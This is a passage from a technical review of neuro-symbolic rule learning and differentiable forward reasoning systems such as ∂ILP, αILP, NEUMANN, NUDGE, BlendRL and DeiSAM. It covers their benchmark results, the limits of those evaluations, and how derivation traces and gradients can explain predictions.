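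A low success rate matters less if the user can recognise a successful run. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system many times and keeping the program with the lowest training loss. If each run succeeds with probability 0.1, at least one of 20 runs succeeds with probability 0.88, and at least one of 50 with probability 0.995. Choosing a model by its training loss normally risks overfitting, but they argue that the risk is small here because the rules cannot contain particular numbers, so ∂ILP cannot simply memorise the examples.

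They also ran Metagol, a symbolic system that searches for programs without gradients. It solved 17 of the 20 tasks within 24 hours and went into an infinite loop on the other three. ∂ILP solved all 20 in at least some runs. The comparison is rough because the two systems need different kinds of template, but it gives little reason to prefer a gradient-based system when the examples are free of errors.

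The case for gradients is stronger when some labels are wrong. A traditional system has to satisfy every example, so one wrong label is enough to rule out the intended program. ∂ILP only has to keep the total loss low. To test this, Evans and Grefenstette swapped the labels of a fixed set of examples in six tasks and measured the mean squared error on test data:

| Wrong labels | Predecessor | Less than | List member | Undirected edge | Connected | Son |
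|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.171 |
| 30% | 0.425 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.400 |

Son is the only one of these tasks that needs a helper predicate, and it has the largest error at 10%. The experiment is good evidence that ∂ILP tolerates a few wrong labels when the program is simple, but it doesn't show whether it does so for harder programs such as Fizz.

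Symbolic systems can also be made to handle uncertain detections while learning rules. FFNSL, which Shindo and colleagues describe as a competitor to NEUMANN, does this by converting a network's outputs into weighted logical statements and then searching for rules symbolically. The weights account for uncertainty during learning, but FFNSL still reasons with true-or-false facts.

### Comparing handwritten digits

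Evans and Grefenstette also connected ∂ILP to images. Each example is a pair of handwritten digits, with the label 1 if the left number is smaller than the right one. A network that they had already trained to recognise digits supplies a probability for each possible number, and its parameters stay fixed. One of the programs that ∂ILP found defines "less than" with a helper, here renamed less:

```
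less(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
less(X,Y) ← less(Z,Y), less(X,Z)
```

The generalisation test withheld every image of certain number pairs. For example, a system might see 2 with 3 and 3 with 4 during training, but never 2 with 4. An ordinary neural network solved the task when it saw all the pairs, but got steadily worse as more pairs were withheld. ∂ILP still did well with 70% of the pairs withheld. A run counted as successful if it reached 96% accuracy, because the digit network is right 98% of the time and has to read two digits. At every setting, some runs failed because of unlucky starting weights.

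The learned rules apply to unseen pairs because they define "less than" in terms of the successor relation. But ∂ILP received that relation as background knowledge, while the ordinary network had to infer the order of the numbers from the labelled pairs. The result therefore shows how well ∂ILP uses background knowledge, and only part of its advantage over the network comes from a better way of learning.

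### Narrowing down general rules

Templates become impractical for lists and trees, because function symbols make the number of possible rules explode. In the structured-examples version, Shindo and colleagues start from a very general rule and make it more specific step by step, which they call refinement. For list membership, the starting rule is mem(X,Y), with no conditions, so that everything is a member of everything. A refinement can do one of four things:

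- add a condition
- replace a variable with a particular thing
- replace one variable with another that is already in the rule
- insert a function symbol, for example by turning Y into [Y|Z], a list with first element Y and remainder Z

A refined rule never derives more than the original did. After each round, a beam search keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring rules and refines those. A rule's score is the number of positive examples it can derive from the background facts.

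The score leaves out negative examples, so the most general rule always scores highest. This is less of a problem because every rule that the search selects for refinement goes on the candidate list, which therefore contains both general and specific rules. The system chooses between them by training the weights on both positive and negative examples.

A more serious weakness is that the search scores each rule alone. A recursive rule for membership derives nothing without a starting point, so it would score zero. The researchers avoided this by including facts such as mem(a,[a]) in the background knowledge. The system then learned the standard program:

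```
mem(X,[X|Y])
mem(X,[Y|Z]) ← mem(X,Z)
```

It also learned to add numbers, join lists, delete an element from a list and recognise subtrees. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative examples, 70% of them for training. With 10% of the training labels wrong, the test error stayed below 0.05 on membership and subtrees, the only tasks tested with noise. The programs were short, with at most one condition per rule and one level of nested function symbols allowed. The researchers named sorting as a task that would need a better set of candidates.

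### αILP's results on images

αILP uses the same kind of search on images. It scores a rule by adding up the values that the rule gives to positive images, and it keeps the 20 best rules in each round. Mode declarations narrow the search by specifying which predicates a rule may use and what types of argument they take. With 500 images for scoring, the search took between about one minute and 17 minutes per task.

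The table shows test accuracy in per cent on four Kandinsky patterns with 20,000 training images each, and validation and test accuracy on the three-class version of CLEVR-Hans. Shindo and colleagues report averages over five runs:

| System | Two pairs | Close together | Red triangle | Five in a row | CLEVR-Hans, validation | CLEVR-Hans, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 50.0 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 99.6 | 70.3 |
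| Object detector + small network | 99.0 | 72.9 | 83.0 | 80.2 | – | – |
| Slot attention + transformer | – | – | – | – | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| The same, trained with feedback on its explanations | – | – | – | – | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| αILP | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| NEUMANN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 97.4 |

With only 2,000 training images per Kandinsky pattern, αILP still classified every test image correctly, while the neural networks got worse.

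These numbers understate how much data αILP needs. As in NSFR, the detector and the predicates for "close together" and "in a row" had already been trained on thousands of annotated figures. To learn the "close together" pattern, αILP only had to pick the predicate for it, whereas the baseline with an object detector had to learn closeness from the image labels.

The CLEVR-Hans figures are not strictly comparable either. The neural networks choose among three classes, whereas αILP and NEUMANN solve a separate yes-or-no problem for each class, and the table gives the average of those results. The drop from validation to test is more informative, because it shows whether a model relies on the misleading features. The drop is 29 points for the convolutional network and zero for αILP.

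αILP's search settings help to explain this. The user sets the search depth, which is the number of rounds. The class 1 rule needs four conditions in addition to those that place the two objects in the image, namely a size and a shape for each, and the depth was 5. If αILP counts rounds as the structured-examples version does, the first round only processes the starting rule, so a depth of 5 allows at most four added conditions. The correct rule just fits, and adding the cube's colour would make it too long. The same is true of all seven tasks, as the depth was always one more than the number of conditions that the correct rule adds.

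Shindo and colleagues describe choosing the depth by starting low and raising it while checking accuracy on the validation images. This favours the shortest rule that is accurate enough. The method works on CLEVR-Hans because the misleading feature is an unnecessary extra condition. It would fail if the misleading feature gave a shorter rule than the true one, because the validation images contain the same feature and checking accuracy on them could not reveal the mistake.

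### Scoring all candidates at once

αILP has to run the reasoner separately for every candidate rule. NEUMANN puts all the candidates into one graph, of the kind that also saves memory, and gives them equal weights. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight at once. A rule's score is the negative of its gradient, so a rule scores highly if raising its weight would reduce the loss.

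For example, suppose the pattern is "contains a red object", and the candidates test for a red, a blue or a yellow object. If every weight is 0.5, one positive and one negative image give these scores:

| Candidate | Value in positive image | Score from it | Value in negative image | Score from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Blue | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
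| Yellow | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In each image, soft-or passes almost all of the gradient to the rule with the highest value. The yellow rule never has the highest value here, so its score stays at zero. Scores from a few images are therefore rough, and a useful rule can go unnoticed if another candidate always has a higher value.

NEUMANN chooses rules by adding random noise to their scores and picking the highest result. It therefore chooses each rule with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, rather than always keeping the highest-scoring ones. In this example, it would choose red 85% of the time, yellow 12% and blue 3%. It then refines the chosen rules and scores the new candidates.

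On list tasks, the time per round rose steeply with search depth in the structured-examples version but stayed low in NEUMANN. The number of reasoner runs in NEUMANN does not depend on the number of candidates, although each run still has to include all of them.

### Learning operations on lists of objects

Besides its questions about imagined scenes, the Behind-the-Scenes benchmark has a learning part. There, each example consists of several images that show the input and output of an operation, such as a row of objects before and after someone deletes one. Shindo and colleagues used NEUMANN to learn three operations: membership, deletion and sorting by colour name. The extracted programs were correct on all test examples. This is the one for deletion, with more descriptive variable names:

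```
delete(Item,[Item|Rest],Rest)
delete(Item,[First|Rest],[First|Shorter]) ← delete(Item,Rest,Shorter)
```

If the item is the first element, deleting it leaves the rest of the list. Otherwise, the first element stays, and the program deletes the item from the rest.

The sorting program defines a sorted list as a permutation of the original list whose elements are in order. It uses the predicates permutation and smaller without defining them, so the user must have supplied these parts of the solution.

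NEUMANN's high accuracy on the questions is mainly evidence about its reasoning rather than its ability to learn rules, because the researchers wrote the rules for turning an image into a list of colours and for answering each type of question. The questions also involve appending and reversing, which were not among the three operations it learned.

### Does the user build in the answer?

Evans and Grefenstette's templates limit the number of variables and control the use of learned predicates, but they do not specify which predicates a rule uses or what form a recursive rule takes. This is relevant to a common objection to inductive logic programming, that the user does the hard part by choosing the template and the system only fills in the details. Evans and Grefenstette reply that this depends on how much the template specifies.

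The template for the even-number task leaves 6,552 possible programs, so it does not contain the answer. But a computer could test that many programs one by one, and the template already specifies one helper with two arguments, which is enough to solve the task.

Evans and Grefenstette concede that the need for templates is the main weakness of their system and of others like it. They tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, and running ∂ILP on each. This removed the need to design templates by hand but required a large cluster of computers.

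In αILP, mode declarations and the search depth play a similar role to templates. The αILP paper acknowledges that handmade background knowledge and restrictions are crucial, and it assumes that the search space contains a rule that classifies the examples perfectly. The choice of predicates can reveal even more about the target rule than these restrictions. For the pattern of five objects in a row with a matching pair, the user supplies a predicate for five objects in a row and others for pairs with the same shape or colour. αILP still has to find the right combination of predicates among many, but it does not discover the concepts.

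Inventing predicates could reduce this dependence. ∂ILP learns the definitions of its helper predicates during training, but the template has to specify how many there are and how many arguments each one takes. NeSy-π, which Sha and colleagues presented in 2023, invents relational predicates from positive and negative images, and other rule learners can then use them in place of handmade background knowledge. In the 2025 system of Wüst and colleagues, a vision-language model proposes the vocabulary before a symbolic search for the rule begins.

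### Learning without a list of rules

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) learns rules without templates or search. It starts from a list of possible conditions instead of a list of complete rules. For each rule and each condition, it learns three weights that add up to 1, one each for including the condition, including its negation and leaving it out. With nine possible conditions, a rule can take 3⁹ = 19,683 forms, but ANDRE needs only 27 weights to represent the choice among them.

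A condition that the rule leaves out counts as 1, so it doesn't affect the "and". Negation doesn't cause the problems it causes in forward chaining, because the values ANDRE negates are fixed before it applies the rule.

ANDRE also replaces the product with a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the lowest value. For conditions with values of 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.81 at the standard setting, while the product is 0.72. A sigmoid then raises the average to 0.96. The output is therefore closer to a true-or-false decision than to a degree of truth and should not be read as a probability.

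Extra terms in the loss push the shares towards 0 or 1 and favour rules that differ from one another. Other terms penalise badly formed rules, such as one whose head contains a variable that never appears in the body. ANDRE recovered the four correct rules for defining grandparents, one for each combination of mother and father.

Sharifi and colleagues report that ANDRE learned a fully accurate program for each of the ten standard tasks they tried. Their table lists ∂ILP's accuracy on even numbers as zero, which conflicts with the success rates Evans and Grefenstette measured, so the table does not reliably show how much ANDRE improves on ∂ILP.

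A test with artificial data says more about rule recovery, because the researchers knew the true rules. They drew the value of each condition at random between 0 and 1, labelled the examples with a known program and then flipped some of the labels. They compared ANDRE with DFORL, a differentiable rule learner from 2024:

| Rules in the true program | Examples | Flipped labels | DFORL accuracy | ANDRE accuracy |
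|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10–30% | 61% | 71% |
| 2 | 500 | 5–45% | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5–25% | 48% | 75% |

ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 true rules across these settings. The accuracies may look low because the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels. If they do, even the true program would reach only 75% to 95% in the last row.

On similar data without flipped labels, replacing ANDRE's operators with products reduced average accuracy from 92% to 76%. The benefit of ANDRE's operators may be smaller with a good object detector, because it produces mostly values near 0 or 1. Random values between 0 and 1 are often in the middle of the range, where the product shrinks quickly as more values are multiplied.

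ANDRE still depends on choices made before training. A separate procedure first converts the facts into a table with one column for each possible condition, such as mother(X1,X2) or father(X2,X3). The columns determine which predicates and variables a rule can use, so they partly serve the same purpose as templates in ∂ILP. Sharifi and colleagues list this conversion as a limitation, along with difficulty representing deeply nested rules and the need for a confidence threshold when extracting rules. They tested ANDRE on symbolic and artificial data but not on images, where a detector's errors tend to be systematic, unlike randomly flipped labels.

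## Tests on images, games and verbal descriptions

Shindo and colleagues wrote the rules for the original NSFR experiments by hand, so the experiments measure how well perception and derivation work together when the rules are correct.

### NSFR with the correct rules

The first experiments use six Kandinsky patterns and two neural baselines. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, learns from the labelled figures alone. The other baseline feeds the output of NSFR's own detector into a small network with five hidden layers. Half of the figures in each set fit the pattern, so guessing would give about 50%. The table shows accuracy on the test figures in per cent:

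| Pattern | Objects | NSFR | Detector + small network | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs with the same shape | 4 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 50.8 |
| Three pairs with the same shape | 6 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 51.7 |
| Two objects close together | 4 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 54.5 |
| Red triangle close to a different object | 6 | 95.6 | 78.4 | 57.2 |
| Five objects in a row, with a matching pair | 5 | 100.0 | 66.2 | 51.9 |
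| Three red, three blue and three yellow objects | 9 | 95.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

Both baselines labelled every training figure correctly, but much of what they learned did not carry over to new figures. NSFR did not train on the pattern labels, and its accuracy on training and test figures differed by at most 1.2 points.

The comparison is uneven because NSFR was given the rule, while the baselines had to infer it from 1,000 to 5,000 figures. The second baseline used the same detector as NSFR, so the gap between them mostly comes from NSFR being given the rule. The experiment does not show whether NSFR could have learned the rule. αILP and NEUMANN, which learned their rules, later provided evidence on that.

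The nine-object set was also easier than the public challenge it comes from, because Shindo and colleagues simplified the problem by removing the counterfactual figures, which are meant to defeat simple guesses about the pattern. NSFR might have made more mistakes on these figures. For example, if a figure has four red objects, two blue and three yellow, mistaking one red object for a blue one gives three of each colour, which fits the pattern. It usually takes several such mistakes to make a random figure fit.

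On the three-class version of CLEVR-Hans, NSFR reached 98.4% on the test images, compared with 70.3% for a convolutional network. The seven-class version gave these results, with the baseline figures taken from Stammer and colleagues:

| System | Validation | Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 96.1 | 84.5 | 11.6 |
| Slot attention + transformer | 96.9 | 91.0 | 5.9 |
| The same, trained with explanation labels | 98.8 | 95.0 | 3.8 |
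| NSFR | 93.6 | 92.2 | 1.4 |

NSFR's small drop is expected because its hand-written rules don't include the misleading features. The 7.8% of test images it got wrong are more informative because, since the rules are correct, these errors must come from perception, the neural predicates or the way the reasoner combines values.

The system with explanation labels beat NSFR by 2.8 points. Shindo and colleagues point out that that system had extra information about which features justify each label. But NSFR had even more help, because it was given the complete rule for every class.

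### Rules that choose actions

A derived fact can recommend an action instead of naming a class. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, used this idea to build NUDGE, a game-playing agent. In one of their games, GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding an enemy. NUDGE learned these two rules, among others:

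```
right_to_key(X) ← not_have_key(X), on_left(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,key)
right_to_door(X) ← have_key(X), on_left(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,door)
```

Both support moving right, but for different reasons. The condition not_have_key is a separate predicate with its own value, so the reasoner does not have to negate anything.

NUDGE combines recommendations for the same move with soft-or, then converts the results to probabilities with softmax. If "right" has the value 0.8, "jump" 0.2 and "left" 0, the agent moves right with 50% probability, jumps with 27% and moves left with 22%. A move with the value 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely as a move with the value 0, so the agent's play stays fairly random unless it always takes the most probable move.

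To find candidate rules, Delfosse and colleagues first train an ordinary neural agent to play the game. A search then adds conditions to simple rules, much as αILP's does, but it scores a rule R by its agreement with the neural agent:

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R)} \sum_{s} \pi_{\text{neural}}(s) \cdot \pi_R(s)$$

The sum runs over recorded game states s. The two π terms are lists of move probabilities, one from the neural agent and one from a policy that has R as its only rule. Their dot product is large if both favour the same moves. N(R) measures how often the rule's conditions hold, and dividing by it stops rules from scoring high just because they apply often.

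NUDGE then trains the rule weights W by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards instead of correct labels. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward v(s) from each state. After a move $a_t$ that earns the reward r, the update is

$$\delta = r + d\,v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad W \leftarrow W + \delta\, \nabla_W \ln \pi_W(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here d is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. If the move turned out better than the critic predicted, δ is positive, and the update raises the weights of the rules that favoured it.

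### How well NUDGE plays

Every agent in these experiments received a list of objects and their properties from the game, so detector errors did not affect the results. The main neural baseline used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Delfosse and colleagues adapted three games to require reasoning. NUDGE scored higher than PPO in 3Fishes, varied less in GetOut and learned faster in Loot. With guided search, NUDGE needed only six rules for 3Fishes and eight for Loot, while an unguided version with 30 and 40 rules, respectively, played worse than both NUDGE and PPO.

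NUDGE's performance also depends on the weights of its rules. In Loot, where the agent collects keys and opens chests, NUDGE scored 5.66 on average. With the same rules but every weight set to 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play.

Some of the learned rules look wrong. In 3Fishes, the agent should eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. One rule, with a weight of 0.78, makes the agent move right "to eat" a smaller fish on its left. An agent can apparently score well despite a few bad rules.

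Delfosse and colleagues also changed the games after training and tested the agents without retraining them:

| Game | Change | Random | PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes | colour decides which fish to eat, instead of size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut | a larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.60 |
| Loot | chests in different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

In the first test, a person replaced the size condition in NUDGE's rules with one about colour. This shows that the rules are easy to edit, but not that the agent adapts by itself. Nobody edited the rules in the other two tests, so those are better evidence that the rules carry over to new situations. In a harder version of Loot, NUDGE scored 9.2 and PPO 8.4, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.2, so the difference may be due to chance.

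NUDGE also played two Atari games using rules written by an expert. It beat DQN, an older neural method, in Asterix and roughly equalled it in Freeway.

### Combining rules with reflexes

Rules are poorly suited to moves that need precise timing, such as dodging a falling coconut. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combine a rule-based policy with a neural network that sees the screen:

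$$\pi(s) = \beta\, \pi_{\text{neural}}(x) + (1-\beta)\, \pi_{\text{rules}}(z)$$

The network receives the pixels x, and the rules receive a list of objects z. Suppose the network gives punching a probability of 0.7 and the rules give it 0.1. If β is 0.9, the agent punches with probability 0.64.

A second set of rules determines β. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to reach a captured joey, these rules favour the network if a monkey or coconut is close and the rule-based policy if nothing is nearby. Training adjusts the network and the weights of both rule sets together, with a small bonus for values of β near 0.5 to keep the agent from switching off either policy.

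BlendRL reasons with NEUMANN's graph, which takes less memory than the tensor. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory could run at most 100 copies of the game at once with the tensor, but more than 500 with the graph.

The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules and predicates. The instructions from Shindo and colleagues already contained each rule in plain English, so GPT-4o only had to translate them into logic. For example, the instructions said that the player should go up when on a ladder and level with it, and that the neural policy should take over when a monkey is close. Shindo and colleagues nevertheless present this as a way to do without an expert.

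GPT-4o also wrote the valuation functions. Its printed closeness function applies a sigmoid directly to the distance, so the value rises as two objects move apart. The code used in the experiments may differ, but such functions need checking. GRAIL, the 2026 successor, instead learns the meaning of spatial relations for each game.

### BlendRL's scores

Shindo and colleagues report these average scores for three Atari games:

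| Game | PPO | DQN | NUDGE | Best other symbolic agent | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,696 | 3,058 | 4,050 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 2,794 | 64 | 2,666 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 253 | 122 | 1,838 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

BlendRL scored highest among the agents in all three games, but it beat the human score only in Kangaroo. Shindo and colleagues list changes to the standard version of two games: in both, the first stage repeats and the starting position is random, and in Kangaroo no coconuts fall. The human scores and those from other papers may not come from the same versions. The comparison with PPO and NUDGE is more reliable because the researchers trained those agents themselves.

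NUDGE scored low in this comparison, where it used the rules written for BlendRL instead of searching for its own. Shindo and colleagues had deliberately left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of those rules to test whether BlendRL's network could make up for the missing knowledge. In Seaquest, NUDGE did worse than random play, which scores 216. The results show that a network can fill gaps in a set of rules, but they leave open whether rules could have covered shooting.

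BlendRL's rules helped it keep scoring after the researchers removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. It could still collect divers and climb ladders, and it averaged 187, 113 and 263 points, respectively. These averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of 106 to 124. PPO scored 0 in all three games. In Seaquest, it had learned to shoot sharks for points and ignore its oxygen supply.

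Replacing BlendRL's hand-specified blending rules with a neural network roughly halved its returns in Kangaroo and Seaquest, so part of its success comes from people specifying when to rely on the logic rules.

### From a description to an object

People often pick out an object by its relations to other things, as in "an object that is on the boat and holding an umbrella". Shindo, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *DeiSAM*, use forward reasoning to find such objects in photographs and mark their outlines. The facts come from a scene graph, a list of the objects in an image and the relations between them. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, turns the description into rules, shown here with more descriptive names:

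```
on_boat(O1) ← on(O1,O2), type(O2,boat)
has_umbrella(O1) ← holding(O1,O2), type(O2,umbrella)
target(O1) ← on_boat(O1), has_umbrella(O1)
```

The first derivation step finds the objects that satisfy each condition, and the second finds those that satisfy both. The segmentation model SAM then traces their outlines. Each condition has its own rule with only two variables, so the computing resources needed grow in proportion to the length of the description.

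GPT-3.5 produced correct rules for 93.65% of the descriptions. The smaller Llama-2-13B produced no correct rules from instructions alone, but it succeeded in more than 90% of cases when given a few examples.

The rules and the scene graph may use different words for the same thing, such as "boat" and "barge". DeiSAM compares word embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and replaces an unknown word with the most similar one in the graph. In a separate test with synonyms, the best embedding model chose the right object only 72% of the time, and one error was matching "sofa" with "pillow" instead of "couch".

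For the main test, Shindo and colleagues generated descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with human-written scene graphs. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 if a system finds every correct object and ranks it above all wrong ones:

| System | One relation | Two relations | Three relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO + SAM | 10.5 | 32.3 | 46.0 |
| LISA | 14.9 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
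| DeiSAM | 65.1 | 85.4 | 87.8 |

LISA is a multimodal language model trained for segmentation. It received only the photograph and the description, whereas DeiSAM also received the human-written scene graph from which the researchers had generated the question and its answer. The table therefore shows that DeiSAM can turn descriptions into rules and apply them to reliable facts, but not that it interprets photographs better than LISA.

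A second test, on RefCOCO+, is also an unequal comparison because DeiSAM had facts that LISA lacked. No scene graphs were available for those photographs, so the researchers used GPT-3 to build them from the descriptions and additional annotations. DeiSAM scored 65.0 to 77.3 on the three parts of the data, and LISA scored 63.0 to 74.9. When the researchers replaced the name of the target with "an object", LISA's scores fell to between 43.2 and 47.6, while DeiSAM's stayed about the same. This suggests that LISA relies heavily on the name.

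DeiSAM used learned perception in a test with rendered scenes like those in Behind-the-Scenes. It had to outline the right object after an imagined deletion or sorting of the objects. DeiSAM scored above 99 and LISA below 13. Slot attention had already learned to recognise the objects in such scenes, so the test is weak evidence of how well DeiSAM would do on photographs.

### Training perception through the derivation

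All the systems above keep their perception fixed while they learn or apply rules. *SoftReason* is designed to train the two together. AbdAlmageed tested it on KVQA, a set of photographs of named people with questions that require facts from the public database Wikidata, such as the country where the person in the picture was born.

SoftReason considers 20 candidate entities and 100 relations for each question. It builds a vector $r_u$ for each candidate u from the image and scores every possible fact p(u,v):

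$$F[u,p,v] = \sigma\big(r_u^{\top} W_p\, r_v + b_p\big)$$

Each relation p has its own matrix $W_p$ and number $b_p$. Three derivation steps then add new facts by joining two relations through a third entity. For example, a person's birthplace and the country it lies in give the person's country of birth.

SoftReason learns these combinations instead of receiving them as rules. It has eight channels, each with two sets of softmax weights over the relations, one to choose the first relation and one to choose the second. If each set puts all its weight on one relation, the channel works like an ordinary rule with two conditions. Otherwise, the channel blends many possible rules, and there may be no simple rule to extract.

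Gradients from the answer loss flow back through the derivation steps to the layers that score facts and link parts of the image to entities. The image encoder is a frozen, pretrained vision transformer. Known Wikidata facts also supervise the fact scores during training, so SoftReason does not learn perception from answers alone.

SoftReason answered 94.3% of the test questions correctly. The best earlier system in the comparison, which used a separate program to identify the people, scored 62.4%. Another system scored 85.2% when it received the person's name from the data set.

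The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. How hard it is to pick the right answer from 20 candidates depends on the other 19, and AbdAlmageed does not describe how they were selected. SoftReason did better on questions that require two facts (98.2%) than on those that require one (93.2%), which is surprising if deriving new facts is the hard part. The test set has no questions that require three. AbdAlmageed did not test a version without the derivation steps, so the results do not show how much those steps contribute.

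In SoftReason's equations, each candidate has an embedding that identifies it during training, but this embedding is set to zero at test time. The layer that links the image to the candidates receives only the image. Unless this layer has a separate output for every entity in the data set, SoftReason can distinguish the candidates only by their position in the list. A high score could then result from the correct answer often appearing in the same position.

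### When the detector is wrong

Detector errors add up in rules that involve many objects, much as wrong answers did in the household tasks of ViPlan. If the errors are independent, the chance of recognising every object correctly is:

| Accuracy per object | 2 objects | 5 objects | 9 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 63% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 39% |

This may explain NSFR's result on the nine-object pattern, where it mislabelled 24 of 500 test figures. If all 24 figures fit the pattern, an error on about one object in 90 would be enough to cause the mistakes. Low confidence could have the same effect even if the detector gives the correct colour the highest score for every object. For example, nine colour values of 0.92 multiply to 0.47, below a cut-off of 0.5.

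Shindo and colleagues tested how BlendRL handles missing objects by hiding objects from the trained agents at random, with probabilities from 10% to 50%. Scores fell considerably. The neural policy still received the whole screen, but the blending rules could not take hidden enemies into account and could leave the rule-based policy in control at the wrong moment. In Seaquest, which has many enemies, games also became much shorter. Training with hidden objects might make the agents more robust, but the researchers did not try it.

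In DeiSAM, the effect of imperfect perception was much larger. Shindo and colleagues replaced the human-written scene graphs with the output of VETO, a trained scene-graph generator. They also combined both sources, with one trainable rule weight for each:

| Source of facts | One relation | Two relations |
|---|---|---|
| VETO | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| VETO and human annotations, random weights | 37.6 | 59.8 |
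| VETO and human annotations, trained weights | 64.4 | 86.6 |

With VETO alone, DeiSAM scored lower than LISA had in the main test, although on different photographs. Training the two weights brought the score back to about what it was with human annotations. This shows that gradients can pass through the reasoner and be used to identify the better source, but training changed only these weights and did not improve VETO itself.

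VETO scores low partly because it learned from an older version of Visual Genome that lacks many of the object types in the descriptions, such as "black shirt". If the scene graph contains no black shirt, no rule about one can succeed. DeiSAM then outlines a randomly chosen object, so the user gets an answer that the system did not derive.

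## Derivations as explanations of predictions

An outline that DeiSAM chose at random looks just like a correct one, so a user has to examine how the system reached its answer to tell them apart. With a forward reasoner, the user can examine the program, the derivation trace, and the gradients of the conclusion with respect to the starting facts.

The program is the set of rules, either written by a person or selected during training. It is the same for every image, so it gives the general criterion for the pattern but does not show which objects met it in a particular image.

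### Tracing kp(img) back to the detector

A derivation trace fills that gap. Shindo and colleagues print something close to one for NEUMANN, which they call a proof history. It has a row for each derivation step and a value in each row for every possible fact. They used these histories to check that two reasoners agree, but a user could read them as explanations. For the two circles, turned on its side and limited to the relevant facts, the history is:

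| Fact | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape(obj1,circle) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| shape(obj2,circle) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| closeby(obj1,obj2) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.727 |
| kp(img) | 0 | 0.016 | 0.655 |

The history lists values but not the links between them. To recover the links, a program can start at kp(img), look up the rule instances that conclude it, keep the one with the largest product, and do the same for each of its conditions until only starting facts remain:

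```
kp(img)                          0.655
    in(obj1,img)                 1
    in(obj2,img)                 1
    same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2)   0.72
        shape(obj1,circle)       0.9
        shape(obj2,circle)       0.8
    closeby(obj1,obj2)           0.9
```

The image fits because obj1 and obj2 are probably both circles and probably close together. The weakest link is the shape of obj2.

The 0.016 for kp(img) after step 1 could mislead a reader, because it comes only from soft-or's error, not from a derivation. A full trace could also mislead, because it would list the same reason twice, once for each order of the objects.

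A trace is also much shorter than a history. In this example, the history has 39 values, for 13 facts at three points in time. The Behind-the-Scenes task has 149,162 possible facts, so a history of five steps would contain about 895,000 values, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one answer.

### Gradients with respect to facts

The gradient for a starting fact is the rate at which kp(img) changes with that fact's value. In the example, both rule instances for kp(img) have the value 0.648, so soft-or passes half of the gradient to each. The derivative for closeby(obj1,obj2) is therefore 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. The derivative for closeby(obj2,obj1) is also 0.36, so if both values change together, kp(img) changes at a rate of 0.72. The shape of obj1 affects both instances, so its derivative is (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

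| Starting fact | Value | Gradient | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| closeby, both orders together | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| shape(obj1,circle) | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| shape(obj2,circle) | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.648 |
| in(obj1,img) | 1 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| in(obj2,img) | 1 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| shape(obj1,square) | 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 |

The least certain condition has the largest gradient, because the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the product of the others. A large gradient therefore marks a fact whose value is worth checking, not necessarily one that the conclusion mainly rests on. Multiplying each gradient by the fact's value gives 0.648 in every case, as expected, because the rule needs every condition. These numbers add up to 3.24, so they are not shares of the result.

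Shindo and colleagues turn the gradients into heat maps. The perception network supplies a mask $M_i$ that marks where object i is in the image, and the heat map adds up the masks with a weight for each object:

$$E = \sum_i \phi_i M_i, \qquad \phi_i = \max_{f \text{ about object } i} \frac{\partial y}{\partial v^{(0)}[f]}$$

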